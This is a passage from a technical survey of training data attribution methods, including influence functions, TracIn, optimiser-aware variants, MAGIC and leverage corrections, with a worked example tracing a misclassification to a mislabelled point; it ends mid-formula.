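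Using the PBRF as a standard may only redefine success, because Bae and colleagues derived it from the influence function formula. Close agreement with it shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that anyone needs the answer. They argue that finding influential or mislabelled examples does not require exact retraining effects. Two later papers also use the PBRF. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which Bae also worked on, uses it to explain its scores for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF instead of retraining. The PBRF works well for comparing solvers, but someone who plans to delete data and train again still needs evidence about retraining.

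### Why predicted influence fades

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) use the training process to examine five assumptions behind influence scores. They find that all but one can be addressed.

| Assumption | Trouble in a network | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is strictly convex | It has many minima and saddle points | An invertible Hessian is enough |
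| Inverting the Hessian is numerically stable | Most eigenvalues are near zero and some are negative | Use only the directions with the largest curvature |
| The path of training does not matter | Retraining may end somewhere else | Differentiate through the training steps |
| The effects of separate steps simply add up | An early change alters every later step | Include the effect of earlier changes |
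| Parameters change in proportion to an example's weight | Two training runs move apart exponentially | None for long training |

Schioppa and colleagues address the convexity assumption by proving that if the Hessian is invertible, there is a unique nearby point where the reweighted loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at the trained parameters. The influence formula correctly gives the direction of that point, but retraining is not guaranteed to end there.

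In the image network, the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue was about −5 and a typical damping value was 0.0001, so ordinary damping could not have stabilized the inversion. Keeping only the directions of large curvature avoids the problem, but *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* found that discarding flat directions made scores worse at predicting the effects of retraining.

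To follow the path of training, let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters after $t$ steps with respect to the extra weight on example $z_j$. For gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_t$,

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t-\eta_t\,g_{j,t},$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss at step $t$ and $g_{j,t}$ is the example's gradient there. The last term is the direct push from the example. The bracket shows what later training does to the differences that earlier pushes created, and TracIn leaves this effect out.

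The bracket shrinks old differences where the curvature is positive and the learning rate is small enough. If $H$ and $g_j$ also stay constant, $r_t$ converges to $-H^{-1}g_j$, the classical influence formula. Where the curvature is negative, old differences grow. With a curvature of −5 and a learning rate of 0.01, a difference grows by 5% per step and would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps if the curvature stayed the same.

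Schioppa and colleagues bound the distance between the two runs after $T$ steps by

$$C\epsilon S\,(1+e^{2AS}),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can change as the parameters move, and $C$ limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the bound grows exponentially with further training, so a first-order estimate may soon be useless.

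A bound can be far too pessimistic, so they also measured the distance. They took a partly trained BERT that classified sentence sentiment and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training. The distance from the unmodified run did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

A second experiment reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples, one at a time, and recorded the effect on 16 test examples after every training step. The runs with and without the reduced weight used the same data order and random numbers, so chance could not explain any differences between them. For BERT, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed near zero. For the ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined steadily.

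Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores predict the effect of a short period of further training, and that they should not be tested against retraining from scratch. They also use the scores this way, correcting errors by training for a few steps on influential examples. Bae and colleagues reach a similar view through a penalty on moving far from the current parameters, which has much the same effect as taking only a few steps.

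Newer work suggests that fading is not inevitable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the derivative through a long training run even if the loss is not convex. The recurrence above shows how this result can be compatible with fading. If training settles where the curvature is mostly positive, old differences shrink and the formula becomes accurate, but if training keeps passing through regions of negative curvature, those differences grow.

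The accuracy of influence scores also depends on the training recipe. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) differentiates through every training step exactly, and tests the resulting scores by retraining with different weights on the examples. For a model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic, the result depended on a small constant inside a square root in the optimiser. With the constant at zero, the scores were not finite. At $10^{-6}$, their rank correlation with retraining was 0.96, and at $10^{-4}$ the model no longer learned arithmetic. The retraining runs resumed from a saved state and used the same data order, so the 0.96 correlation applies only to changes to one particular run. It still shows that a first-order estimate can stay accurate over a stretch of real training if the training process is smooth enough.

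### Influence on a distribution of models

Another response is to consider the distribution of outcomes over training runs instead of a single run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define *distributional influence* as the difference between the behaviour measure's distribution when the example is in the training set and its distribution when the example is left out. The difference can be measured by the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the mass of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

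To estimate it without retraining for every example, they train several models on the full data, compute $r$ for each and shift each model's parameters accordingly. The shifted models approximate models trained without the example. They tested this by predicting the effect of removing a group of examples from a small regression dataset about concrete, and the shifted models were closer to the retrained models than the original models were. They also confirmed by retraining that removing certain handwritten digits mainly changes the variance of a prediction, as with the training point in their toy problem.

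*f-INE* (2025) turns the same idea into a hypothesis test. It compares the distribution of gradient dot products between the query and the whole training set with the distribution after one example is removed. It defines that example's influence as how easily the two distributions can be told apart. The paper takes this approach because ordinary influence scores varied considerably when only the random seed changed.

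Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of the trained network. They draw parameters $w$ near the trained ones $w^*$ from the distribution

$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_i L(z_i;w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how far the samples may stray, and record the losses of the query and of each training example for every sample. With positive scores for helpful examples, the influence is the covariance of the two losses. If versions of the network that do badly on a training example also tend to do badly on the query, that example gets a positive score.

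This is close to the classical formula. If the loss is roughly quadratic near $w^*$, the samples follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $(nH+\gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is again the Hessian of the average loss. If the losses of the query and the training example are also roughly linear over the range of the samples, their covariance is $g^\top(nH+\gamma I)^{-1}g_j$, a damped influence score. Where the loss is not quadratic, the samples also reflect higher-order effects that a single Hessian does not capture.

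On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues' method predicted retraining results about as well as EK-FAC did, slightly better on small training sets and slightly worse on large ones. It did worse on a small language model, Pythia-14M, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. Sampling is the main weakness of the approach, because poor samples bias the scores and nobody yet has a good rule for choosing settings such as $\gamma$. For the largest models, they measured only speed and memory use, so how well the method predicts retraining results there is unknown.

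A second Bayesian method is less suited to explaining errors. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score examples by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without them. A single example's score has no sign, so it does not separate helpful examples from harmful ones. It also does not use the training example's label directly, only the gradients of the network's output. The method could identify which examples constrain a wrong prediction, but a person would still have to work out whether each one made that prediction more or less likely.

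### Reading a score for one wrong prediction

Explaining an error is one of the easier cases for influence functions. A misclassified query usually has a high loss, and in most of the comparisons by Basu and colleagues, influence estimates agreed better with retraining for the highest-loss test image than for one with a typical loss. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the rank correlation was 0.36 for the highest-loss image and 0.09 for the typical one. Agreement was also better at the top of the ranking, so it makes sense to inspect the top few dozen training examples and ignore differences in rank further down.

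A low score is weaker evidence. The toy model with examples A and B showed that an example the network has fitted perfectly can score zero even if the network learned everything relevant from it. A mislabelled example that the network has memorised may therefore be missing from the top of the list.

Averaging scores over several trained models often improves them. Vary and colleagues explain that it reduces noise both from the trained model and from the attribution method, such as sampling in EK-FAC. Averaging is one reason recent methods predict retraining on random subsets much better than the early single-example tests would suggest. But an average describes the training procedure, and someone explaining an error may be asking about one deployed model. It helps to check first whether the retrained models make the same mistake. If they do, averaged scores are probably the better guide.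 If only the deployed model makes it, the average includes models that had no error to explain, and it is safer to compute the scores on the deployed model and average only over the method's randomness.

Even an accurate influence score does not show which feature of a training example mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues tested a language model on grammatical patterns and facts, and trained a second model without the relevant sentences to confirm that the ability to handle each pattern or fact depended on them. On average the sentences with high influence scores were relevant, but some lacked the pattern or fact and had something else in common with the query. If a misclassified photograph of a cat and a high-scoring training photograph labelled "dog" both show a red sofa, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the label, the animal or the sofa was responsible.

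## TracIn and other gradient dot products

An influence function describes how a finished model would respond to a change in its training data. Pruthi and colleagues introduced TracIn in 2020. It follows the training run and attributes to each training example the changes in the query's loss that occurred while the model was learning from that example. Unlike influence functions, TracIn does not assume that training has reached a minimum, an assumption that causes much of their trouble in deep networks.

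### From one training step to a score

Suppose that training uses one example per step. At step $t$ the model has parameters $\theta_t$, and a step on example $z_t$ changes them to $\theta_{t+1}$. The query is not in the training set, but each step changes its loss too. The ideal score for a training example $z_j$ adds up the falls in the query's loss over all the steps that used $z_j$:

$$\sum_{t:\,z_t=z_j}\big[L(z;\theta_t)-L(z;\theta_{t+1})\big].$$

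To compute this, one would have to choose the query before training and measure its loss at every step. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use a first-order approximation. For a small step,

$$L(z;\theta_{t+1})\approx L(z;\theta_t)+\nabla L(z;\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z_j;\theta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Substituting this gives

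$$L(z;\theta_t)-L(z;\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_j;\theta_t).$$

The dot product is positive when a step that lowers the training example's loss also lowers the query's.

In practice, each step follows the average gradient of a minibatch of $b$ examples. There is no obvious way to divide the actual change in the query's loss among them, but the first-order change is the average of one term per example, so each example gets its own term divided by $b$.

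A long run still has too many steps to store. The practical version, which Pruthi and colleagues call TracInCP and most other papers simply TracIn, uses $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_j,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z;\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_j;\theta_i).$$

This assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It also evaluates the gradients at the checkpoint rather than when training used the example. Pruthi and colleagues see some advantage in this, because the score no longer depends on the order in which a particular run visited the data.

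The formula also works for examples outside the training set. For these, it estimates what a step on the example would have done at each checkpoint, so one could use it to compare candidate examples before adding any of them.

### What the scores add up to

Over the whole training set, the ideal scores add up to the total fall in the query's loss, $L(z;\theta_0)-L(z;\theta_T)$, because each step uses exactly one training example and the losses at the intermediate steps cancel. If a classifier starts by giving each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 and ends by giving the query's true class 0.02, the query's loss rises from 2.3 to 3.9, so the scores sum to −1.6. Influence scores, by contrast, sum to zero for every query at a minimum of the training loss, because the training gradients sum to zero there.

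The practical version departs from this property in three ways. With minibatches, the scores add up to a first-order estimate of the change in loss rather than the actual change. Using checkpoints means the gradients are not taken at the moments when the updates happened. Restricting the calculation to one layer omits the contributions of the others.

Pruthi and colleagues tested the first-order approximation on a network with 240,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they compared the estimated change in loss at each training step with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that the approximation holds over a single step, but it does not show that the method divides a batch's effect correctly among its examples, or that removing a high-scoring example would change the final prediction.

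### Checkpoints, factors and projections

Pruthi and colleagues advise taking checkpoints from stretches of training where the loss falls steadily. At the start the loss fluctuates, and after convergence the training gradients are too small to add much. On the digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last checkpoint did. In a search for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, using the checkpoint after 30 passes through the data turned up more deer and frogs, while using the one after 150 passes emphasised trucks more, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. The learning-rate weights seem to matter less, since weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results.

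Many published comparisons do not follow this advice. For example, the "TracIn" baseline in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses only the final checkpoint, which reduces the method to one gradient dot product. At that checkpoint, most training examples have tiny gradients, and the ranking depends largely on the few that the model has not fitted. A poor result for such a baseline is weak evidence against summing over checkpoints.

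For a fully connected layer, there is an exact shortcut. If the layer receives the input vector $a$, and $d$ is the gradient of the loss at its output, then the gradient for the weights is the matrix $da^\top$, which has rank one. The dot product of two such matrices is

$$(d\cdot d')\,(a\cdot a').$$

The last layer of ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so the shortcut reduces the multiplications per pair of examples from about two million to about 3,000.

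At the output layer, $a$ is the embedding and $d$ is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the label. Last-layer TracIn therefore multiplies embedding similarity, which is all a nearest-neighbour search uses, by a term that measures how much the two examples' errors agree.

When the gradients cover more layers, one can compress them by random projection, as TRAK does. One can then store the compressed vectors for each checkpoint, join them end to end and search quickly for the highest scores with a standard nearest-neighbour library.

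But the projection adds noise. If it reduces each gradient to $r$ numbers, the projected dot product of two unrelated gradients of length 1 has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt r$, or 0.026 for 1,472 numbers. In a search through a million training examples, chance would produce a few values near 0.13, so a true value of 0.05 would be hard to pick out.

### Self-influence and mislabelled images

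The best-known evidence for TracIn comes from a search for wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then changed the labels of 10% of the training images, each to the wrong class that the network found most likely. They trained a new network on the altered data and ranked the training images by *self-influence*, an example's score on its own loss:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert\nabla L(z_j;\theta_i)\rVert^2 .$$

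A mislabelled image should have high self-influence, because the network can learn its label only from the image itself. The first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. The first 20% of a random order would contain 20% of them. The comparison used only the last layer for all three methods.

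The rival methods were also at a disadvantage because they used only the finished model. By the end of training, the network had fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, so the mislabeled images no longer stood out. TracIn also used earlier checkpoints, when many of the wrong labels probably still had a high loss. Some of its advantage may therefore come from those checkpoints, and a plain average of each image's loss over the same checkpoints might have done nearly as well.

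Passing this test is little evidence that a method can explain an individual error. Self-influence is a sum of squared gradient lengths for a single example, whereas explaining a misclassified query requires knowing whether a training example's gradient points along the query's gradient or against it. A method could get every such direction wrong and still find mislabelled images perfectly. High self-influence also does not prove that a label is wrong. Liu and Pruthi show a correctly labelled picture of an oscilloscope that scored high because it was unusual, showing only the trace and none of the instrument.

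Pruthi and colleagues traced a single error, the microphone mentioned earlier that a network classified as a band-aid. They used a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with three checkpoints and last-layer gradients projected to 1,472 numbers. They removed training images that the network misclassified, because such images have large gradients and rank high for many unrelated queries. They suggest that more photographs like the query might fix the error, which is plausible, but they did not add any and retrain. They present the case as an illustration, not an evaluation.

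### Which layers to use

Most applications of TracIn to large networks use only the last layer, for speed. In 2022, Yeh, Taly and colleagues argued in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that this is a poor choice for text classifiers. Examples share much of what the last layer represents, so nearly all of them change the same weights during training. Many of these changes are large but cancel one another, so the weights hardly move even though almost every training example gets a large score.

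A layer's constant terms, or biases, show the effect most clearly. Suppose half the training examples pull a bias up and the other half pull it down with equal force. The bias stays at zero throughout training, but it adds a positive or negative term to the score of every pair of examples. Yeh and colleagues measure this cancellation by dividing the total length of all the training gradients, weighted by the learning rate, by the distance the parameters moved. In a small network that sorted news articles by topic, this ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights. The network had only 102 biases among more than 21,000 parameters outside its word embeddings, but leaving them out made the score clearly better at finding examples whose removal changed a prediction.

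Yeh and colleagues tested the scores by removing the training examples ranked as most helpful or most harmful to a query, retraining, and measuring the change in the model's score for the query's true class. Removing helpful examples should lower that score, and removing harmful ones should raise it. The table gives averages over different numbers of removed examples, with biases left out.

| Layer used | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
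|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

Deleting the examples that last-layer TracIn ranked as most harmful made the right answer *less* likely on average. This is the most important result for someone trying to repair an error.

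Their remedy, TracIn-WE, uses the word-embedding layer, which holds one vector per word. An example has a gradient only for the words it contains, so the score reduces to a sum over the words that the query and the training example share:

$$\sum_{w\in z\cap z_j}\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial\theta_w}\cdot\frac{\partial L(z_j)}{\partial\theta_w}.$$

Each word's gradient reflects its context, because it has passed back through the whole network, so this does more than match words. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs that all contained the word "not". The dot product for "not" was 0.34 between two pairs that used it in the same way and had the same label, and −0.12 when the labels differed. It was closer to zero, at −0.05, when one of the pairs used it in the phrase "not only".

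Unlike most attribution scores, the sum also shows how much each word contributes. In one example, a training comment labeled "non-toxic" contained both "lazy" and "end it" and harmed the predictions for two toxic test comments. "Lazy" contributed −7.6 of the total score of −9.2 for the first test comment, and "end" contributed −3.12 of −3.45 for the second.

Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a small BERT on 50,000 comments. For each of 40 test comments, they removed between 10 and 100 training examples and retrained ten times for each number removed. Removing the most harmful examples according to TracIn-WE raised the score for the true class by 0.149 on average, compared with 0.023 for last-layer TracIn. With RoBERTa, the gain from TracIn-WE was only 0.033, compared with 0.003 for last-layer TracIn and 0.023 for last-layer influence functions. Yeh and colleagues chose the test comments at random,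 so a model with 96% accuracy can have misclassified only a few. They say their finding about the last layer applies only to classifiers in which training changes the whole network.

Cancellation does not by itself make a score wrong, because if two groups of examples pull a weight in opposite directions, removing one group would let the weight move. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) argue in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* that the cancellation ratio is not a reliable guide. They added noise to eight language datasets, fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30% of training examples with the worst scores and retrained. The middle attention layers gave better scores than the first or last layers. The experiment tested dataset cleaning, with scores combined over many validation examples, so it does not directly contradict the results for single queries.

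*Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested whether gradients could match a paraphrased text with its original among five similar candidates. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, cosine similarity between full gradients identified the original 99.3% of the time. When the model wrote the answer to the paraphrased prompt, the rate fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Gradients from some feed-forward components averaged about 26%, and a selected subset of components did better than the full gradient or a random projection.

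The only consistent finding across these studies is that including more parameters does not always improve the ranking. For text classifiers, the best evidence on individual predictions supports using the word embeddings, but it makes sense to compare them with a middle layer in a few deletion tests.

### What later training does to a push

TracIn gives full credit for a push at the moment it happens, even if later steps undo it. *SGD-influence*, which Satoshi Hara and colleagues proposed in 2019, follows the push to the end of training. If step $t$ had left out $z_j$, the query's final loss would have been higher by about

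$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(z;\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_sH_s)\Big]\nabla L(z_j;\theta_t),$$

where $H_s$ is the Hessian on the batch at step $s$. The query's gradient now comes from the final model, and the bracket carries the push through every later step, as in the recurrence given earlier.

The earlier two-parameter model shows the bracket's effect. Its training loss has a curvature of 1 along the first parameter and 0.01 along the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies a change in the first parameter by 0.9 and a change in the second by 0.999. After 100 steps, less than 0.01% of the first change remains, but about 90% of the second does. If training visits the same example at every step, the remaining changes add up to 1 for the first parameter and 100 for the second. These totals are the inverses of the curvatures, as in the influence function, whereas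 TracIn would treat the two directions alike.

The missing Hessian therefore matters most for predicting the effect of removing an example if that example influenced the model early in a long training run.

### When the optimiser is not SGD

TracIn's derivation also assumes plain SGD, while most modern networks are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers keep a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. Apart from weight decay, an AdamW step is

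$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon},$$

where the hats mark a correction for the averages' starting values and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The division enlarges steps for parameters whose gradients are usually small.

This can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a training example has the gradient (1, 0.01), and these are also the usual gradient sizes for the two parameters. If we ignore the running average in $m$, Adam moves the parameters in proportion to (1, 1). For a query with the gradient (0.1, −1), the ordinary dot product is 0.09, so the example looks slightly helpful. Using Adam's direction instead gives −0.9, so the example is harmful.

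Pruthi and colleagues noted that other optimisers would change the step-by-step formula, but they expected the checkpoint version to stay the same. Later work gives reason to doubt this. One correction, LESS, takes the dot product between the query's gradient and the training example's Adam direction. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, describes how to compute that direction from the averages stored just before the step. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives another one-step score for Adam. Neither score includes the example's effect on later steps through $m$ and $v$.

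Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, do follow it with AdamW-influence, which tracks how leaving an example out of one update would change the parameters and both averages until the end of training. To check the scores, they left examples out of single updates, repeated the rest of the run and measured the change in the final loss. The table shows rank correlations between the scores and these measured changes for models trained with AdamW, at the highest and lowest learning rates in each setting.

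| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
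| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction raised the correlation in every case, by 10% to 500%. The largest relative gain was the least useful, since it only raised a correlation from 0.015 to 0.090. But for GPT-2 and Llama, the correction roughly doubled several correlations that were already well above zero. Deng and colleagues did not test TracIn. It also assumes SGD, so it probably has a similar problem with AdamW, but the size of its error could be quite different.

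The learning rate made as much difference as the optimiser. A larger step takes the parameters further from where the first-order approximation holds, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly near the end of training at every learning rate tested, but less accurately for earlier batches. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error in each example's influence score that needs no retraining. For small digit classifiers, its rank correlation with the actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could help identify unreliable scores.

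### Differentiating through the whole run

SGD-influence needs the Hessian at every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues) introduces SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and Hessians within each as if their statistics stayed constant. SOURCE can then use averages to estimate how a change in the weights carries through a whole segment at once. If training reaches a minimum of a fixed loss, the result is about the same as an influence function's. Unlike an influence function, SOURCE can also give separate scores for different stages, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. It did well in the paper's own comparison with other methods.

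MAGIC avoids this approximation by differentiating the final query loss with respect to a weight $w_j$ on each training example, working backwards through every optimiser update, including Adam's. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward replay of training gives the derivatives for all the training examples and takes an amount of compute comparable to training. They report that these derivatives predict the effect of removing data almost perfectly. Andrew Ilyas, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to create MAGIC.

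Each query normally needs its own replay, which takes a lot of compute for thousands of queries but may be acceptable for one important error. Because differentiation is linear, one replay can handle a weighted sum of query losses, for instance over a group of similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues use this to estimate scores for many queries from a smaller number of replays.

Exact derivatives do not guarantee correct predictions over a long training run. *MathaMAGICal* applied MAGIC to the full 30,518-step training run of its arithmetic model, which has 86 million parameters. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as it passed backwards through the run. Even the lower rate would multiply it by more than $10^{50}$ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size gave finite scores, but their linear datamodeling scores were only 0.17 and 0.22 in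 two runs, close to chance.

Short stretches worked much better. In a model with 152 million parameters, windows of 100 steps scored between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, a window of 400 steps scored −0.08, although it also used a different batch size. When the random seed, batch size or optimiser changed, MAGIC's scores for the same pieces of text had a rank correlation of at most 0.09. MAGIC can therefore explain what a particular model learned over a short stretch of training, but its rankings are a poor guide to which examples would matter in a new run.

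### When a plain dot product may be enough

Some evidence suggests that leaving out the Hessian can do less harm than the theory predicts. In Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri's tests on flipped labels, LiSSA did worse than using no Hessian, which shows that a bad approximation of the inverse Hessian can be worse than none. A closer approximation does not always help either. Sindlinger and colleagues found that correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues did not clearly improve their results. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the record of the identity approximation as mixed.

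The formula for SGD-influence suggests that the omission is safe when the product of the learning rate, the number of later steps and the curvature is small, because the bracket then stays close to the identity matrix. With a learning rate of 0.00001, 100 later steps and a curvature of 100, the product is 0.1, so a push loses about a tenth of its strength. The product could be this small in a short fine-tuning run, although the steepest directions of a large language model can have a curvature in the thousands. Over a long run from random parameters, the product is usually far too large.

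A short run did not make the gradient dot product accurate in *MathaMAGICal*. Computed at a single checkpoint, it had a linear datamodeling score near zero on the same windows that MAGIC predicted well. This baseline used raw gradients, which ignore both the optimiser and the Hessian, and the experiment does not show which omission caused the low score. For a model trained with Adam, it seems sensible to correct for the optimiser first, because this needs only Adam's stored averages and no Hessian.

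## One wrong prediction scored by every method

A model with two parameters and four training points is small enough that every score can be computed by hand and checked by refitting. Its output is $f(x)=w\cdot x$, and the sign of the output is the predicted class. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. The model has no hidden layers, so a point's feature vector serves as its embedding.

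| Point | Features | Label | Output after fitting | Error $f-y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | +1 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −1, truly +1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | +1 | 4/3 | 1/3 |

Setting the gradient of the summed loss to zero gives $6w_1=2$ and $3w_2=-3$, so the fit is $w=(1/3,-1)$. The Hessian $H$ of the summed loss is diagonal, with entries 6 and 3, the curvatures along the two parameters. Every training output has the same sign as its recorded label, so training accuracy does not reveal that point 3 is mislabelled.

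The query is (2, 1), and its true label is +1. The model outputs 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, so it misclassifies the query. An example's gradient is its error times its features, so the query's gradient is −4/3 times (2, 1).

| Score | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding dot product | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.894 | 0.447 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| Gradient dot product at $w=(0,0)$ | 4 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
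| Gradient dot product after fitting | 16/9 | 0 | −4/3 | −4/9 |
| Influence function | 8/27 | 0 | −8/27 | 0 |
| Query output after removal and refitting | −1 | −1/3 | 1/9 | −1/3 |

Point 3 is the only point whose removal corrects the query's prediction, and all three gradient-based scores rank it as the most harmful. Of the two similarity scores, the dot product ranks point 1 first because its vector is the longest, while the cosine ranks point 3 first. Both points are one unit from the query in Euclidean distance. Deleting point 1, the top dot-product result, would make the error worse, since the output would fall from −1/3 to −1. The cosine picks out the mislabelled point by coincidence, as it would be 0.949 even if the label were right.

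Point 2 has no error after fitting, so its final gradient and its influence are both zero. Removing it does leave the fit unchanged, because the other three points lead to the same parameters. But its gradient was not zero at the start of training, and a step on it would have pushed the query towards −1. If TracIn used both checkpoints with equal weights, it would give point 2 a score of −1, which reflects that early push but is wrong as a prediction of the effect of removing the point.

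Point 4 shows what the Hessian adds. Its output of 4/3 is above its label, so another training step on it would lower both its output and the query's, and the gradient dot product therefore marks it as harmful. But the loss on the other points has twice as much curvature along the first parameter as along the second. Refitting the model without point 4 moves the parameters to (4/9, −11/9), and the two parameter changes cancel exactly at the query, leaving its output unchanged.

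Point 4's gradient score also changes sign between the two checkpoints, from 1 to −4/9, because squared error penalises an output that overshoots its label. With the logistic loss, a probability cannot overshoot its label, so this reversal would not occur.

### Leverage

The Hessian here is that of the summed loss, so each influence score directly estimates the effect of removing a point. For point 3, the influence function predicts that the query's output will rise by 2/9, to −1/9, which would leave the query misclassified. Refitting without point 3 gives 1/9, which classifies it correctly. The difference comes from leverage, which the influence function does not account for.

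In least squares, every output is a weighted sum of the training labels. For the query it is

$$f(q)=\tfrac23y_1+\tfrac13y_2+\tfrac23y_3+0\,y_4,$$

where each weight is $x_q^\top H^{-1}x_j$. Statisticians collect the weights for the training points' own outputs in the hat matrix. Hoaglin and Welsch, in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, explain that it shows how much each label influences each fitted value. A point's leverage is the weight of its label in its own output:

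$$h_j=x_j^\top H^{-1}x_j.$$

The four leverages are 2/3, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2.

Removing a point has the same effect as changing its label until it equals the model's output, because removing a point that the model fits exactly doesn't change the model. Point 3 has the label −1 and the output −2/3. The influence function in effect raises the label by 1/3, to the current output. But the point's leverage is 1/2, so the output rises by half as much as the label, which is 1/6. The label then has to rise another 1/6, which raises the output by 1/12, and so on. In total the label rises by 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 2/3, twice the influence function's 1/3, so the effect on the query also doubles, from 2/9 to 4/9.

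In least squares, the division by $1-h_j$ mentioned earlier gives the exact change:

$$f_{-j}(q)-f(q)=\frac{x_q^\top H^{-1}x_j\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)}{1-h_j}.$$

Leverage triples the effect of removing point 1 and doubles that of removing point 3. The influence function gives the two points scores of equal size and opposite sign, but removing point 1 moves the output by 2/3 and removing point 3 moves it by only 4/9. Correcting for leverage can therefore change the ranking of points as well as the size of their scores. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that influence functions can fail to find the single most influential point even in linear regression. In the paper's illustration, removing the point with the highest leverage changes the test prediction most, but the influence function ranks a different point first.

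This example is extreme because it has only four points for two parameters. In least squares, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so they average 1/2 here. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues expect first-order estimates to be accurate when a single point is removed from a large training set. *TICDA* (2026), which attributes predictions on tabular data, gives a more precise condition for least squares with a penalty on large weights. With $n$ examples and $d$ features, the average leverage is below $d/n$, and the error of the influence estimate approaches zero as the leverage does. With fewer examples than features, leverages approach 1 and the estimate is inaccurate.

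A few points can have extreme leverage even when the average is low. In the hospital data, the average leverage was well under 1%, but the four children were extreme points. An error on an unusual query often traces back to unusual training examples, so it makes sense to check the leverage of each top-ranked example individually.

For logistic regression the division by $1-h_j$ is no longer exact, but it is still a good approximation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, use the leverage

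$$h_j=p_j(1-p_j)\,x_j^\top H^{-1}x_j,$$

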